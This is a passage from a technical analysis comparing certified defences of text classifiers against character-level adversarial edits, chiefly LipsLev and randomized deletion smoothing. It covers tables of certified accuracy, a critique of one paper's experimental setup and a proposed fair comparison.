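Transformers present a more basic difficulty because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no limit on the change in output per edit holds for all inputs. Researchers have modified image transformers or computed limits that hold only near one input, but both approaches are hard to extend to Levenshtein distance. Transformers that read single characters would avoid the tokenizer, but they do poorly on character-level classification. Random deletion avoids these problems because it works with any base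 classifier.

### The one direct comparison

In an appendix, Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied random deletion of characters to the same networks. They used the sample sizes from *RS-Del*, a deletion rate of 90% and an error rate of 5%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at one and two edits.

| Dataset | Norm | LipsLev | Random deletion | Seconds per text, LipsLev | Seconds per text, deletion |
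|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Euclidean | 74.8%, 38.8%, 13.9% | 48.2%, 4.6%, 0.9% | 0.010 | 1.7 |
| SST-2 | Euclidean | 70.0%, 14.6%, 0.7% | 59.2%, 22.4%, 4.9% | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Fake-News | 1-norm | 98.0%, 91.3%, 75.3% | 77.3%, 66.0%, 54.0% | 0.014 | 1.9 |
| IMDB | maximum | 74.6%, 31.4%, 5.9% | 6.9%, 0.9%, 0.0% | 0.005 | 1.6 |
| IMDB | Euclidean | 60.6%, 8.7%, 0.9% | 48.4%, 33.7%, 18.4% | 0.002 | 2.1 |

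LipsLev certified more texts on AG-News and Fake-News with every norm, and random deletion certified more on SST-2. Across all twelve combinations, deletion took 0.6 to 2.2 seconds per text, about 110 to 1,100 times as long as LipsLev, but it was still faster than the exhaustive check and covered two edits. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only LipsLev can practically certify more than one edit.

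Random deletion had several disadvantages in this test. The most serious is that the networks had apparently never seen a thinned text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that they verified the models from their main experiment and do not mention retraining. They attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of the predictions. But Huang and colleagues always train the base classifier on thinned copies, and in *CERT-ED* the same deletion rate lowered accuracy on AG-News by 3 points, compared with 27 here. (Those experiments used words and a much stronger model, so training may not account for the whole difference.)

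Deleting characters also does more damage than deleting words. At a rate of 90%, "this film is far too long and almost never funny" keeps about five characters, perhaps "smoae". Word deletion at the same rate also leaves about a tenth of the text, but each surviving word is intact. A particular five-letter word survives character deletion once in 100,000 copies, and two neighbouring characters survive together once in 100. A network that responds to patterns in windows of 5 or 10 characters therefore detects almost none of the patterns it learned.

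A lower deletion rate might have worked better. A rate of 90% can certify at most 6 edits, but the comparison stops at 2. A rate of 80% can certify at most 3 and keeps twice as many characters, although certifying one edit then requires 70% of the votes instead of 60%. The appendix reports only one rate.

The appendix cites only *RS-Del*, whose basic formula ignores the runner-up topic's score. On AG-News, which has four topics, the formula from *CERT-ED* might have certified more texts.

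Randomized deletion's better results on SST-2 don't show much either. Its clean accuracy there was 56% to 59%, little better than guessing, and a classifier that gives nearly every input the same label is easy to certify.

### A score far below chance

The strangest results are on IMDB, a task with two classes, where the smoothed network scored 6.9% with the maximum norm. Random guessing would score about 50%. The paper doesn't specify whether abstentions count as errors. If they do, they could explain the low score, but the votes would have to be almost evenly split on most of the reviews.

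The choice of test reviews is a likelier cause. IMDB stores its negative and positive reviews in separate folders, and the experiments used the first 1,000 test items. If nobody shuffled them, they all have the same label, and a network that usually predicts the other label on text with deletions would score close to zero. This would also explain why the results vary so much between training runs. With the Euclidean norm, the smoothed networks averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 36 points, as one would expect if some mostly predicted the right label and others the wrong one. Even without deletion, the standard deviation was 4 to 7 points on IMDB, against less than half a point on AG-News and SST-2.

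For the other two norms, the reported standard deviation of the smoothed results is exactly zero, even for running time, which suggests a single run instead of three. The IMDB figures for both methods are therefore weak evidence.

According to C4DT, the public code includes training scripts, verification methods and pre-trained models, which should be enough to check whether the networks were retrained, how abstentions count and how the reviews were selected. The code could also clear up another discrepancy. The appendix defines the smoothed classifier as the average of the network's scores over random copies, but the proof in *RS-Del* is about shares of votes. Raw scores have no upper limit, so the proof would not apply to their average.

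### Converting words into characters

The *CERT-ED* results allow an indirect comparison, because a certified radius of 2 words covers any single character edit.

On AG-News with 90% word deletion, the median radius was 3 words and clean accuracy was 91.7%. At least half of the texts therefore had a radius of 2 or more words, which covers any single character edit. Even if all the misclassified texts were in that half, about 42% of texts were both correctly classified and certified against such an edit. LipsLev certified 38.8%, with a clean accuracy of 74.8%. On IMDB, the same calculation gives at least 38% for word deletion, with a clean accuracy of 88.3%, while LipsLev certified 31.4%, with a clean accuracy of 74.6%.

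For one character edit, deleting whole words from the input of a pretrained language model gave better certificates than LipsLev on both datasets, and clean accuracy was 14 to 17 points higher. The proof also covers insertions and deletions anywhere in the text. However, the test samples differ, and much of the accuracy advantage probably comes from RoBERTa, which is far larger than LipsLev's networks and was trained on far more text. The guarantee is also probabilistic and requires thousands of runs of the model.

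The comparison at two character edits is unresolved because it requires a word-level certificate with a radius of 4 words, and the published median radii are smaller. Converting a character-level certificate into a word-level one doesn't work either, because replacing a whole word usually takes more than two character edits.

### Radius, cost and accuracy by method

The radii in this table come from different datasets and are not a ranking.

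| Method | Element | Certified radius | Loss of clean accuracy | Model runs per certificate | Guarantee | Permitted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion, Sleipnir2 | byte | median 137 | 2.4 points | 5,000 | probabilistic | any |
| CERT-ED, 90% deletion, IMDB | word | median 2, mean 2.35 | 5.2 points | 5,000 | probabilistic | any |
| AdaptDel, 90% floor, IMDB | word | mean 2.86 | 5.5 points | thousands | probabilistic | any |
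| LipsLev, AG-News | character | median 0; 38.8% of texts at 1 edit, 13.9% at 2 | 20.6 points (measured on SST-2) | 1 | deterministic, but proven only for substitutions and changes at the ends | convolutional networks of the type in the theorem |
| Interval bounds, AG-News | character | 1 at most | no separate figure | up to 85,686 | deterministic | networks that sum over positions before the output layer |
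| Exhaustive check, AG-News | character | 1 at most | none | up to 85,686 | deterministic and exact | any |

Smoothing also takes more compute than LipsLev, even for predictions that don't need a certificate, because a smoothed filter runs on many copies of the input and takes a vote for each prediction, while LipsLev's network runs once.

### Why 137 bytes is not more than two characters

The figures of 137 bytes, a few words and two characters are different kinds of statistics. The byte figure is a median over programs and mostly reflects the chosen deletion rate. The word figures are medians or means over texts. The character figure is the largest distance at which LipsLev was tested on three of the datasets, and LipsLev certified at most 14% of their texts at that distance.

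The radii are still hard to compare when expressed as shares of the input, because a percentage does not show how many edits an attacker needs. One character is about 0.4% of an AG-News item, and 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical program. On AG-News, Charmer lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 62.2% with one edit and to 46.5% with two. In the malware tests, the attacks that changed only a few dozen bytes almost never evaded the undefended detector. A radius of two characters may therefore rule out more working attacks on a news classifier than a radius of 137 bytes does on a malware detector.

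Ranking the two methods directly would require an experiment in which both certify the same texts against the same character edits. AG-News and Fake-News would be suitable datasets, with test items drawn at random. LipsLev would have to use a constant valid for insertions and deletions in both training and certification. For random deletion, the networks would have to be trained on texts thinned at several rates, and the four-topic AG-News task would need the formula from *CERT-ED*. The results should show certified accuracy at each radius for networks with similar clean accuracy, and list abstentions separately.

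Using the same small convolutional network for both methods would isolate the effect of the certificate. A second comparison could use the best model each method permits, which for random deletion would be a pretrained transformer. This would show what a defender could obtain in practice, and it could include word deletion by using the conversion above.

The experiment would require certifying 1,000 texts with each of 15 small networks (three training runs at each of five deletion rates). At 1.7 seconds per text, this would take about seven hours on the A100 graphics card that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used.
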